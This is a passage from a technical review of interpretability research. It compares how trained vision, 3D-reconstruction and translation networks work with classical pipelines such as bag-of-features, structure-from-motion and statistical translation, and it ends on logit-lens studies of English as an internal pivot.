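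Geirhos and colleagues suspected that the training pictures were responsible, because textures may be enough to sort ImageNet's photographs. To test this, they repainted the whole training set in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer helped identify the objects. Training on these pictures raised ResNet-50's shape share from 22% to 81%. The architecture was the same in both cases, so the network could learn to use shape, but training on ordinary photographs did little to encourage it. Doshi (2025) provides further evidence that convolutional networks can learn to use shape. When training rewarded it, ordinary convolutional networks learned to link short edges into complete contours in a human-like way, without the feedback connections that earlier explanations of this ability had assumed.

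### A bag of small patches

If local clues are enough to classify ImageNet photographs, a bag of visual words might describe a network's behaviour better than a part-based model does. Brendel and Bethge (2019) tested this in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* by building a network that has to work like a bag of visual words. Their BagNet is a ResNet-50 altered so that each activation in the last convolutional layer depends only on a small square of the photograph. The network estimates how strongly each square suggests each category, then averages these estimates over the whole photograph, so its answer doesn't depend on where the squares were.

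The standard test has 1,000 categories. "Top-5" accuracy is the percentage of images for which the right category is among the network's five best guesses.

| System | Top-5 accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Best bag-of-features systems before deep learning | about 75% |
| BagNet, squares of 17 × 17 pixels | 80.5% |
| BagNet, squares of 33 × 33 pixels | 87.6% |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 92.9% |

A square of 33 × 33 pixels covers about 2% of a standard 224 × 224 photograph. Brendel and Bethge give examples of how BagNets can recognise objects from pieces this small. The networks often identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers are often photographed holding one up. They recognised book jackets by their lettering, and so confused the jackets with printed T-shirts.

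This result shows that a bag of patches can nearly solve the task, but not that standard networks solve it that way. To test whether they do, Brendel and Bethge needed predictions that would fail for other designs. One is that rearranging a photograph should reduce accuracy only slightly. They scrambled photographs with an algorithm that keeps local patterns but destroys the overall layout. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the scrambled images very hard to recognise.

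The other prediction is that each piece of an image contributes the same amount of evidence whatever else is in the picture, as it does in a bag-of-features model with a linear classifier. If hiding a bicycle's wheel lowers the evidence for "bicycle" by 3 and hiding its saddle lowers it by 1, hiding both should lower it by 4. If a network instead recognises a bicycle from the wheel and saddle in the right arrangement, hiding either might destroy most of the evidence, and hiding both would do little further damage. Brendel and Bethge tested many photographs, comparing the effect of hiding several pieces together with the sum of the effects of hiding each one alone. In VGG-16, pieces more than about 30 pixels apart hardly interacted. Such pieces interacted more in deeper and more accurate networks.

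The VGG-16 result is stronger evidence than the ResNet-50 result because VGG-16 does not average over positions. ResNet-50 ends with that average, as a bag-of-features model does, so its designers built in part of the method, as engineers did when they initialized speech filters with mel spacing. VGG-16's last layers receive a separate activation for each position and could have learned to use the layout, but evidently they made little use of it.

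Brendel and Bethge concluded that deep networks had improved on older systems mostly through better fine-tuning, without a qualitatively different strategy. This is too strong for the deeper networks, given the interactions they found there. The conclusion also covers only how the evidence is combined. Inside each square, a BagNet replaces SIFT and the list of visual words with many layers of learned processing, which may be nothing like the older descriptors. Still, the bag of visual words predicted VGG-16's behaviour better than the sequence of edges, parts and objects did.

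### Texture or local shape?

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the finding about texture and identify three problems with the images and procedure that Geirhos and colleagues used. The "texture" of a chair or a clock also included its colours and pieces of its outline. The algorithm painted the texture over the background as well as the object, so there was more of it for a network to detect. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards judging by shape.

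They also object to inferring reliance from a forced choice. A network might favour an elephant's skin over a cat's outline when both are present, yet still recognise cats well without texture. So they removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each photograph into 9 tiles and shuffling them, and local shape by doing the same with 36 tiles. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the altered images, and this time people chose from written category names.

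The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy on unaltered photographs.

| | 9 shuffled tiles | 36 shuffled tiles | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXt V2, a modern convolutional network | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
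| ViT, a vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP, a vision transformer trained with captions | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy when the texture in images was smoothed, and nearly three-quarters when the images were cut into 36 tiles and shuffled. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture.

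The comparison is not quite even, because the alterations differ in strength. In the researchers' measurements of 800 photographs, smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling 36 tiles left only about 18% of the shape. The network might have lost much more accuracy if smoothing had removed as much texture as shuffling removed shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods reduce each kind of information without eliminating it, and that cutting a picture into tiles adds artificial edges. They also chose most of the photographs because a ResNet-50 classified them with high confidence, so the results may not hold for harder ones.

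Much of the disagreement is about the word "texture". Geirhos and colleagues defined it as a pattern whose statistics are the same throughout a region, and accepted that the pattern could be made of small shapes. A picture filled with bottles is a bottle texture by their definition. Burgert and colleagues count the outline of each bottle as local shape. A network that recognises bottles by the curve of their necks, wherever the necks appear, would therefore count as biased towards texture under the first definition and reliant on shape under the second.

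In comparing networks with the older designs, what the features are called matters less than whether they have to be in the right arrangement. SIFT descriptors record edges, so a bag of visual words built from them is a collection of local shapes, and a finding that networks rely on local shape would fit that design well. The result for 9 tiles fits it too, since the basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy without the overall layout. But people kept 96.5% of theirs, so this test is little help in learning how either networks or people use overall shape when it is available.

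The drop with 36 tiles is harder to interpret. Each tile is about 37 pixels wide, so most squares of 33 × 33 pixels would cross a cut between unrelated tiles, and even a BagNet might do badly. Testing BagNets on the same altered pictures would help to show whether the basic ResNet-50 needs contours longer than a tile or is only disrupted by the cuts.

### Newer vision models

Modern training raised the accuracy that ResNet-50 kept with 36 shuffled tiles from 27.6% to 61.8%, and CLIP nearly matched people on every alteration. These results don't show that newer models use overall shape as people do, because shuffled tiles contain almost no overall shape. A model that still succeeds must be getting enough information from the fragments. Some training procedures also alter pictures in ways that resemble the tests, such as blanking out squares, which may have given the newer models an advantage.

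Architecture alone does not explain the improvement. The vision transformer and the ResNet-50 with modern training had very similar results, while EfficientNet, another convolutional network, kept only 24% of its accuracy with 36 tiles. Burgert and colleagues also cite earlier studies which found that texture bias comes mainly from the training objective and from how the training images are altered. Those studies also found that deeper layers contain information about shape that networks do not consistently use, so a probe that correctly detected shape in those layers would not show that the network used it.

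The features a network uses also depend on the type of picture it is trained on. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on everyday photographs, medical images and aerial or satellite images, then repeated the alterations. The networks for everyday photographs depended most on local shape. The medical networks generally depended more on colour, which often carries diagnostic information. The aerial and satellite networks lost much more accuracy than the others when texture was smoothed. Fields and residential areas have characteristic surfaces but no fixed outline, so a part-based model would have been a poor guess about what these networks compute.

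## Do 3D-reconstruction networks rebuild classical camera geometry?

A network can classify many photographs from small fragments without using their positions, but reconstructing a scene in three dimensions requires working out where everything is. The hand-built method for this task, structure-from-motion, relies on exact laws of geometry that hold for any pair of cameras. If Marr was right that the problem determines the computation, a trained network should resemble the hand-built method more closely here than in most other tasks.

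### Structure-from-motion

Structure-from-motion takes photographs of a scene from unknown positions and works out both the shape of the scene and where the cameras were. COLMAP, the most popular program of this kind, works in stages:

1. Feature detection finds distinctive points in each photograph, such as the corner of a window, and describes each one with a list of numbers such as a SIFT descriptor.
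2. Matching pairs up points with similar descriptions in different photographs, then discards pairs that don't fit a single consistent camera movement.
3. Pose estimation uses the remaining matches to calculate how the cameras were placed and turned relative to one another.
4. Triangulation extends a ray from each camera through its image of a matched point, and places the point where the rays meet.
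5. Bundle adjustment refines all the cameras and points together.

Bundle adjustment looks for the cameras and points that minimise

Σ |xᵢⱼ − π(Cᵢ, Xⱼ)|²

where xᵢⱼ is the place where point j appears in photograph i, and π(Cᵢ, Xⱼ) is the place where it should appear according to the current estimates of camera Cᵢ and point Xⱼ. The program alternates between adding photographs and readjusting its earlier estimates.

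Pose estimation depends on a rule called the epipolar constraint. Suppose two people photograph the same street, and a lamp appears as a dot in the first photograph. The dot fixes the lamp's direction from the first camera but not its distance, so the lamp could be anywhere along a ray. The second photographer, standing off to one side, would see that ray as a line across the picture. The lamp must therefore appear somewhere on this line in the second photograph. In symbols,

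x₂ᵀ F x₁ = 0

Here x₁ and x₂ are the lamp's positions in the two photographs, each written as (across, up, 1). F, the fundamental matrix, is a 3 × 3 table of numbers. Multiplying F by x₁ gives the line, and the equation means that x₂ lies on it.

The simplest case is two identical cameras side by side, facing the same way. F then has the rows (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, −1) and (0, 1, 0). If the lamp is at (3, 2) in the first photograph, F x₁ is (0, −1, 2). For a point (a, b) in the second photograph, the constraint becomes −b + 2 = 0, so the lamp must also appear at height 2. Its horizontal position depends on how far away it is.

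F depends on the cameras' lenses and relative positions, not on the scene. Eight good matches are enough to calculate it.

### Networks that replace the pipeline

DUSt3R, VGGT and Depth Anything 3 are transformers that reconstruct a scene without running these stages. In each, an encoder first processes every photograph separately, and later layers exchange information between photographs. DUSt3R takes two photographs and outputs a 3D position for every pixel, measured from the first camera. VGGT accepts up to hundreds of photographs and outputs the cameras, the distance to each pixel, its 3D position, and features for tracking points between photographs. Depth Anything 3 outputs a distance and a ray for each pixel. None of the three learns to output F.

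Their training does reward closely related things, however. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *VGGT*, give the quantity that training minimises as

error = camera error + depth error + 3D position error + 0.05 · tracking error

A simple formula converts camera positions and lens settings into the fundamental matrix F, so a network that predicts cameras well has the information needed for F. Tracking a point means finding it in the other photographs, so training a network to track points also teaches it some matching directly. DUSt3R has no tracking task, but it starts from the weights of CroCo v2, a network that learned to fill in hidden parts of one photograph using another view of the same scene. This pretraining probably also encourages matching.

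In *VGGT-Ω*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) enlarged the design to as many as 10 billion parameters and found that accuracy kept improving. The new model outputs only cameras and distances, but its training still includes an error term for matching.

### Camera geometry in the middle layers

In *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models*, Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025) asked whether these three networks use geometry as the classical pipeline does or mainly rely on what scenes usually look like. They trained a small probe at each layer to predict F for a pair of images, using both real scenes and computer-rendered objects. They scored each prediction by its Sampson error, roughly the distance in pixels between correctly matched points and their epipolar lines.

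In VGGT and Depth Anything 3, F became recoverable quite suddenly around layers 12 to 14, and the predictions improved further towards the last layer. A valid F must also have a smallest singular value of zero, which ensures that all the epipolar lines in a photograph meet at one point. The probes' predictions came closest to satisfying this condition in the same middle layers, although the probes' training didn't enforce it. Linear probes had larger errors but showed the same pattern.

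Presence therefore holds for camera geometry. This is not very surprising, because VGGT has to output the cameras, so information equivalent to F must be there by the end. The probe may also calculate F from a representation of the camera's position, in which case the network need not represent F itself. The same kind of probe did much worse on earlier layers, which is more informative because it indicates where the information appears.

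In DUSt3R, by contrast, a probe could already recover F fairly well from the first layers that combine the two photographs, and its accuracy fell slightly towards the final layers.

### Attention heads that match points

To find out where the geometry comes from, Bratulić and colleagues looked for attention heads that match points. They divided each photograph into patches. For each patch in one photograph, they checked whether the patch that received the most attention in the other photograph showed the same part of the scene.

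VGGT has many such heads between layers 10 and 16. They begin to match points just before F becomes recoverable at layers 13 and 14, and the classical pipeline also matches points before it estimates F. Earlier layers tend to match things of the same kind, such as one chair leg with a different chair leg. Depth Anything 3 also matches points mostly in its middle layers. In DUSt3R, matching is already strong in the first layers that combine the photographs, which fits with F appearing early in that network.

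The researchers then tested use by attention knockout, a form of ablation that sets chosen attention values to zero. They tried four versions, from the broadest to the most precise:

- switching off a whole head
- removing its attention to the other photograph
- removing its attention to a 5 × 5 block of patches around the true match
- removing only its attention to the true match

The researchers calculated F from the cameras that each network then predicted. Knocking out the best matching heads made the predictions of VGGT and Depth Anything 3 so inaccurate that the researchers counted them as complete failures. In VGGT, knocking out four heads in a single layer was enough to do substantial damage. Knocking out heads in randomly chosen early or late layers had no significant effect. DUSt3R was vulnerable in its early layers, where its matching heads are. The two broadest knockouts often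 left it unable to produce a valid camera position.

This is good evidence that the network uses the matches, especially the more precise knockouts, which leave most of a head's other activity intact. But the control heads came from different layers, so knocking out an equal number of non-matching heads in the same middle layers would show more clearly whether the loss of matching causes the damage. Bratulić and colleagues caution that the heads may have other functions whose loss contributes to the damage. They also found that removing only the exact matches did less harm, apparently because the network could still recover some of the geometry from neighbouring patches.

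You, Lyu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result by another method in *RegimeVGGT*. They shuffled the information that VGGT's attention uses to find patches, one layer at a time, and measured how much the outputs changed. The effect was concentrated in layers 11 to 18 and peaked at about layer 15 for cameras and layer 14 for depth.

They also found that the late layers matter more than single-layer tests suggest. When they skipped the exchange of information between photographs in all of the last six layers, the reconstructed surfaces stayed accurate, but camera accuracy on long sequences fell from 0.92 to 0.63, where 1 is perfect. So although VGGT's middle layers do most of the matching, its final camera estimates also depend on later exchanges.

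Another classical stage, the rejection of irrelevant images, also appears in VGGT, but not where the classical pipeline puts it. A web search for photographs of the Statue of Liberty may return some pictures of other things, which COLMAP can discard because their matches don't fit. Han, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Outlier View Rejection in Visual Geometry Grounded Transformers*, mixed irrelevant pictures into sets of photographs and compared VGGT's activations for the relevant and irrelevant ones. The difference grew with depth and was largest in the last layer, although VGGT was never trained to reject irrelevant pictures.

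VGGT still reconstructed the irrelevant pictures, which damaged the result. Han and colleagues had to use the last layer's activations to remove those pictures and then run VGGT again. A probe or a similarity score would indicate that VGGT rejects outliers, but VGGT uses the information too little to replace COLMAP's outlier-rejection stage.

### Matching what the photographs don't show

A classical matcher compares how points look, so it can't match a point that is hidden in one of the photographs. Bratulić and colleagues tested whether VGGT can by covering small regions of one photograph with white patches. About half of the attention heads that had matched a point before it was covered still attended to its correct location. The Sampson error rose only slightly for VGGT, but clearly for two pipelines that combined a separate matcher with the eight-point algorithm.

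The researchers conclude that VGGT fills in missing matches from what it learned in training. They suggest that this knowledge may come from its encoder, DINOv2, which was trained partly to predict hidden parts of images. The network might instead work out a hidden point's location from its visible neighbours, which would require less knowledge of particular objects. Either way, its matching heads fill in missing matches, which the classical stage does not do.

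Scenes with repeated objects show both the advantage and the limit of this. The researchers arranged identical symmetrical objects in a circle. When shadows made the positions distinguishable, VGGT could often use the shadows, while the classical methods failed. When the lighting was symmetrical too, every method failed because the photographs no longer contained enough information to tell the positions apart.

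Wang and colleagues also show VGGT reconstructing a scene from two photographs that don't overlap. Structure-from-motion can't start on such a pair because there are no shared points to match. VGGT must therefore be able to estimate the layout without matching points, at least in some cases.

Networks that estimate depth from a single photograph always have to work without matches. For them, the older theory is a list of pictorial cues that psychologists compiled from studies of human vision, rather than the epipolar constraint. For example, distant objects look smaller and appear closer to the horizon. In *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, van Dijk and de Croon (2019) tested which of these cues a network called MonoDepth used. They focused on two that seemed likely to help with its training pictures, which came from a camera on a car.

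Each cue gives a formula for the distance Z:

Z = f · H / h (from apparent size)

Z = f · Y / y (from vertical position)

Here f is the camera's focal length in pixels, H is the object's real height, and h is its height in the picture. Y is the camera's height above the road, and y is how far below the horizon the object touches the ground in the picture. Suppose f is 700 pixels, the camera is 1.5 metres above the road, and a van 1.8 metres tall is 15 metres away. The van is then 84 pixels tall in the picture and touches the road 70 pixels below the horizon, so both formulas give 15 metres.

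A car's vertical position and its size in the image normally agree about its distance, so ordinary pictures can't show which cue a network uses. Van Dijk and de Croon made the cues disagree by pasting cars into street scenes. When they changed only a car's vertical position, MonoDepth's estimate still followed the distance, though less precisely, but when they changed only its size, the estimate stayed the same.

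Using vertical position requires knowing the camera's tilt, and MonoDepth only partly corrected for it. When the researchers shifted the horizon, the horizon implied by MonoDepth's depth estimates moved about 0.7 times as far. The network also failed to detect a fridge and a dog pasted onto the road until the researchers added a dark shadow underneath, like the one under a car. These results cover one network trained on one set of pictures, and they don't show how it works internally.

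### Refinement from layer to layer

Gaubil, Starý and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Multi-View Transformers*, tracked the reconstruction through the layers of DUSt3R, VGGT and Depth Anything 3. For each layer, they trained a probe to convert its activations into 3D points. Each probe handled one patch at a time, so it couldn't compare the two images and align them itself. They trained the probes on rendered indoor scenes and tested them on 500 image pairs from other scenes.

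The network's estimate of the 3D shape in the first picture was already fairly accurate when it left the encoder, before the network had compared the two pictures, so it must have come from cues within that single picture. The second picture's points began in the wrong place and gradually moved into position.

How quickly the points moved depended on the image pair. The researchers compared the 20% of pairs that each network reconstructed best (the easy pairs) with the 20% it reconstructed worst (the hard pairs). For the easy pairs in DUSt3R, the share of points close to their final positions rose from 5% to almost 50% after one block of layers. For the hard pairs, the share was less than half as high. Some hard pairs needed several blocks before the second camera was facing the right way.

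The speed also depended on which layers fed the output, a design choice that has little to do with geometry. When the researchers trained new networks whose output came only from the last layer, most of the improvement happened early. The improvement was slower when the output also drew directly on earlier layers, so the layer at which a good reconstruction appears depends partly on how engineers connected the output.

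Gaubil and colleagues found that cross-view attention, which operates between photographs, accounted for about 70% of the improvement in how well the two sets of points agreed. Single-view attention, which operates within one photograph, accounted for nearly all the improvement in the shape formed by the second photograph's points. In one example, cross-view attention moved those points towards the right place but bent a flat wall, and single-view attention then straightened it.

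An intervention supported this account. Replacing one layer's attention in DUSt3R with an even spread over all patches increased the disagreement between the two views by an average of 448% for cross-view layers and 68% for single-view layers. Part of this gap is unavoidable, since only cross-view attention can carry information between photographs. The finding that single-view attention repairs shapes is less predictable, and this repair has no obvious counterpart among the classical stages.

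Matching improved along with the reconstruction in DUSt3R, where the accuracy of the best matching head in each layer rose from 40% to nearly 90% over six blocks. The classical program also revises its estimates, but it normally finds its matches before it calculates any camera poses. VGGT therefore follows the classical order only in that matching first becomes prominent before camera pose does. The order is hard to see in DUSt3R, where both are present from the start.

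In a preliminary experiment, Gaubil and colleagues replaced the attention of DUSt3R's matching heads with the true matches. If the network calculated the cameras from those matches as COLMAP does, this should have improved the reconstruction. The reconstruction did not improve, and it became slightly worse when they did this for both pictures. This may be because they included every head with more than 2% matching accuracy, and many of those probably have other functions. The later layers may also be adapted to the less exact attention they normally receive.

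The gradual improvement resembles bundle adjustment, but Gaubil and colleagues decline to call it iterative optimisation. Bundle adjustment repeatedly applies the same rule to reduce an explicitly calculated error. In these networks, each layer has its own weights and makes its own learned update, and nobody has found a layer that calculates such an error.

In *Déjà View*, Burzio, Fischer and colleagues (2026) built a network that is closer to the classical design in that it applies one block of layers up to 16 times. With the same training data and computing power, sharing one block's weights across all 16 steps raised the share of accurately placed points from 61% to 66%. On one set of photographs, the accuracy of the network's best matching head rose from 45% after the first pass to 80% after the last.

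Repeating one update evidently works well for this task, but the engineers built the repetition into the network, so this isn't evidence that VGGT or DUSt3R learned it. Even with the repetition built in, the network differs from a classical optimiser, which should settle on an answer and stay there. When Burzio and colleagues ran the network for many more steps than in training, some activations kept growing and its accuracy eventually collapsed.

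These networks match points and need the heads that do so, but no one has traced how they get from matches to a camera position. It therefore remains unproven that they follow the classical procedure. One test would be to redirect the matching heads to where the points would appear if the second camera had moved a metre to the left. If the network calculates the second camera's position from the matches, its prediction should also move a metre to the left.

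## Do translation networks align words, reorder them or pass through a common language?

Statistical machine translation, the main approach before neural networks, began by matching words in two languages. Engineers chose the parts of the system and estimated the numbers inside each part from large collections of translated text.

### The parts of a statistical translator

The program first aligns words by estimating, from many pairs of translated sentences, which words translate which. Researchers at IBM published the standard models for this in 1993. The simplest model repeatedly uses its current translation probabilities to divide the credit for each target word among the source words that might have produced it, then recalculates the probabilities from those shares.

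Suppose the only data are the pairs "das Haus" / "the house" and "das Buch" / "the book", and every translation starts out equally likely. After one round, "das" translates as "the" with probability 0.5 and as "house" or "book" with probability 0.25 each, because "the" appears in both pairs. "House" is now more likely to come from "Haus" than from "das". After the next round, the probability that "das" means "the" rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and the probability that "Haus" means "house" rises from 0.5 to 0.57.

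Moses, a popular statistical translator, uses these alignments to build a phrase table, as *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022) describes. The table lists short sequences of words with their possible translations and probabilities. *Automatic Post-Editing for Machine Translation* (2019) explains that phrases work better than single words because the extra context helps settle what an ambiguous word means.

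A reordering model then scores the order of the phrases. If aᵢ is the source position of the i-th phrase in the translation, the usual version, which *LSTM Neural Reordering Feature for Statistical Machine Translation* (2015) sets out, distinguishes three cases:

- monotone, if aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁ = 1
- swap, if aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁ = −1
- discontinuous, for any other jump

In German, "has / eaten / the apple" becomes "hat / den Apfel / gegessen", so the English phrases appear in the order 1, 3, 2. The jump from 1 to 3 is discontinuous, and the move from 3 back to 2 is a swap. *A Survey of Word Reordering in Statistical Machine Translation* (2015) calls reordering one of the hardest parts of the task.

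Finally, a language model scores how fluent the result is in the target language. The program searches for the translation with the best combined score from the phrase table, reordering model and language model, so it uses all three together on each candidate rather than running them one after another.

An older approach translates through an interlingua, a language-neutral representation of meaning, instead of linking words directly. One program analyses the source sentence into the interlingua, and another generates the target sentence from it. Ten languages have 90 translation directions, but an interlingua system needs only ten analysers and ten generators. The interlingua is hard to design because it has to include every distinction that any of the languages makes. For example, French has "savoir" for knowing a fact and "connaître" for knowing a person, so the analyser must determine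 which one an English "know" means. It takes less work to translate first into a widely used language such as English, called a pivot, and from there into the target language.

### Attention as word alignment

Early neural translators squeezed the whole source sentence into a list of numbers of fixed length and wrote the translation from that. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this was a bottleneck, and let the network look back at the source words as it wrote. In a common version of their method, the network compares its current state s with the activation hᵢ for each source word and turns the results into weights:

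αᵢ = exp(hᵢ · s) / Σⱼ exp(hⱼ · s)

If the comparisons for three source words give 2, 0 and 0, the weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The network then uses the weighted sum Σ αᵢhᵢ to choose the next word.

The weights are positive and add up to 1 across the source words, like the shares of credit in the IBM model, so researchers read them as alignment probabilities. *A Character-Level Decoder without Explicit Segmentation for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) explains them this way. Bahdanau and colleagues reported that the alignments in their examples agreed well with intuition.

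Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, tested this reading by comparing attention with alignments from fast-align, a statistical aligner. They measured how often the source word with the most attention was the aligned word, and how much of the attention went to aligned words.

| Translation direction | Most attended word is the aligned one | Attention on aligned words |
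|---|---|---|
| English to German | 77.2% | 63.2% |
| German to English | 14.9% | 16.0% |
| English to Czech | 76.1% | 59.7% |
| Czech to English | 78.0% | 63.3% |
| English to Russian | 73.4% | 64.1% |
| Russian to English | 72.5% | 65.0% |

Fast-align makes mistakes too, so a 75% match does not mean that attention was wrong a quarter of the time. But German to English is a clear exception. In the sentence Koehn and Knowles examined, all the attention seemed to be off by one word. The network still translated well, so good translation evidently does not require attention to peak on the word being translated. They knew of no intuitive explanation and considered the case an outlier, although they had seen equally large mismatches with other training data.

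Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, used alignments that people had made for 508 German–English sentence pairs. They measured the alignment error rate,

1 − (|A ∩ S| + |A ∩ P|) / (|A| + |S|)

where A is the set of links a system proposes, S is the set that the annotators were sure of, and P also includes links they thought possible. If the annotators are sure of ten links and list no others, and a system proposes ten of which seven are right, the rate is 1 − 14/20 = 0.30. GIZA++, a program based on the IBM models, scored 0.31. One neural translator scored 0.37. Another, whose attention did not take its own earlier choices into account, scored 0.60.

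The match also depended on the type of word. When the network produced a noun, 68% of its attention went to the aligned source words. For verbs, only 49% did, and much of the rest went to adverbs, auxiliary verbs, subjects and objects. But the network predicted verbs more accurately than nouns. Ghader and Monz conclude that translating a verb requires attention to other words. This is plausible, since the subject can determine whether the English verb should be "comes" or "come". However, they did not change the network's attention to see whether its verb predictions got worse, and verbs may be easier to predict for other reasons.

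### Reading the alignment one step later

When a transformer is about to write a word of a translation, its input is the previous word, so its attention at that step may relate to that previous word. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation*, recovered much better alignments from the same networks by reading the attention for each word one step later, when that word was the input. The table gives error rates as percentages, after merging the alignments from both translation directions.

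| | German–English | French–English | Romanian–English | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention at the usual step | 28.1 | 16.0 | 30.9 | 28.9 |
| Attention one step later | 17.9 | 6.6 | 23.9 | 20.2 |
| GIZA++ | 17.8 | 6.1 | 26.0 | 18.5 |

The error rate also depended on the layer. For German to English, reading one step later gave an error rate of 20.9% at layer 3 and 81.5% at layer 6. In the trained network, layer 3 best aligned the word just written, and layer 5 best aligned the word about to be written. Chen and colleagues chose the layers where the networks for the two directions agreed best, which required no human alignments.

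This might explain the German–English case that puzzled Koehn and Knowles, since the alignments would look one position off if attention mostly followed the word just written. However, Chen and colleagues do not discuss that case, and they studied transformers rather than the older, recurrent design that Koehn and Knowles studied.

The better alignments are good evidence that the network aligns words, but not that it uses these alignments to choose each translated word. The attention produces them only after the network has output the word, which is too late to affect that choice. In a statistical translator, alignment determines which translations are available. The network may instead use the later alignment to track its position in the source sentence. The noisier alignment at the usual step could still guide the choice of words.

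Zenkel, Wuebker and DeNero (2019), in *Adding Interpretable Attention to Neural Translation Models Improves Word Alignment*, added an attention layer to a transformer and also obtained alignments comparable to those of GIZA++. The layer had to predict each target word from the source alone, and they adjusted its attention to make the known target word more probable. Like a trained probe, such a layer is evidence only that the transformer contains alignment information.

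### When the network learns each ability

Statistical translation systems have separate components for fluency, word translation and reordering. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2021), in *NMT Training through the Lens of SMT*, asked when a neural translation system acquires these three abilities. They saved copies of their networks throughout training, had each copy translate held-out sentences, and measured each ability from the translations.

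To measure fluency, they trained simple language models on text in the target language to predict a word from the one to four words before it, then used these models to score the translations. To measure word translation, they used BLEU, a standard score for overlap with a human translation, and the share of next words that the network predicted correctly.

For reordering, they aligned each source sentence with its translation and counted the chunks, C, that kept the source order. For a sentence of M words,

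reordering score = 1 − (C − 1) / (M − 1)

A translation that keeps the source order exactly is one chunk and scores 1. A six-word translation that puts the second half of the source first (4, 5, 6, 1, 2, 3) has two chunks and scores 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. Lower scores mean more complicated reordering.

The networks went through three stages:

1. They learned to produce common text in the target language. For the first 500 training steps, the English–Russian network wrote only the ten most frequent tokens. Then came frequent pairs of words and longer stock phrases, mostly unrelated to the source.
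2. They began to use the source. Quality rose quickly, and the translations became nearly word-for-word.
3. They refined the word order. BLEU hardly changed during the second half of training, but the reordering became more complicated and more natural for the target language.

Another measurement supports the boundary between the first two stages. Voita's overview *Neural Machine Translation Inside Out* describes a method for dividing the influence on each predicted word between the source sentence and the words already written. During training, the source's share first fell, then rose rapidly, and then changed little. The three stages also appeared in an older recurrent network and in a transformer trained like a language model on the source and its translation as one continuous text.

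The finding was useful in non-autoregressive translation, in which a network predicts all the words of a sentence at once. This is fast, but the network can't adjust one word to fit another, so it learns better from simple, regular translations. Engineers therefore usually train it on the output of an ordinary neural translator, called the teacher, instead of on human translations. Voita and colleagues used a teacher from step 40,000 of training instead of the finished one from step 200,000. The earlier teacher translated almost as well but reordered words less, and the network trained on its output scored 1.1 BLEU points higher.

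However, the stages describe the order in which the network learns. Once trained, it doesn't have to write fluent nonsense, correct the words and then rearrange them each time it translates a sentence. The stages also can't match an order of computation in a statistical translator, because its three components score each candidate together. The network may learn in this order only because common words are easy to learn and long-distance reordering is hard. A network with a single mechanism for everything could improve in the same order.

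To show that a network has a separate reordering component, a researcher would need to find a part whose removal put the translated words back in the source order without changing the words themselves. Voita's overview gives some evidence that single parts can specialise. In one network, an attention layer with access to the previous sentence learned to link an ambiguous "it" to its noun, such as "heart". Translating "it" into Russian requires this link because the pronoun must match the noun's gender. The researchers knew where to look because they had made that layer the only route from the previous sentence. In ordinary transformers, they found that only a few attention heads contributed much to the predictions, and that some of these linked verbs with their subjects or objects. Engineers once programmed these jobs as separate features, but none of the jobs is reordering.

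### English words in the middle layers

Large language models can translate without a component built for translation, and they can answer questions in dozens of languages. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) asked whether Llama-2, whose training data was about 90% English, uses English as an internal pivot language.

They used the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to earlier layers, as Billa did with speech models. When the model was translating the French "fleur" into Chinese, the lens showed "flower" in the middle layers and the Chinese word at the end. In the largest version, with 80 layers, they found three phases when averaging over many words:

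| Layers | What the logit lens shows |
|---|---|
| 1–40 | No clear prediction |
| 41–70 | The right word in English |
| 71–80 | The right word in Chinese |

The lens can only output words, so this result could look like a pivot even if the network doesn't use one. Suppose a language-neutral representation of a flower has a score of 3 for the English word and 1 for the Chinese word. The lens will then make "flower" e² ≈ 7 times as probable as the Chinese word, although the representation is in neither language.

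Wendler and colleagues found signs of this. They measured how strongly the activations pointed towards output words in general, on a scale where a typical output word scores 100%. The activations scored about 20% until layer 70 and about 30% at the end, so the lens missed most of what they contained. The researchers concluded that the model works with concepts that lie closer to English words than to words in other languages, rather than with English itself.

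Part of the apparent detour through English may also come from how the model splits words into tokens. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, Chinese became probable at least as early as English, while in the other languages English came first. All the Chinese words in the test were single tokens, compared with 13% of the Russian ones.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* that English plays a stronger role. They had four models write sentences in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, and used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared at intermediate layers. For Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, which was trained on 23 languages. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, but in Llama and Aya, function words such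 as articles and prepositions seldom did.

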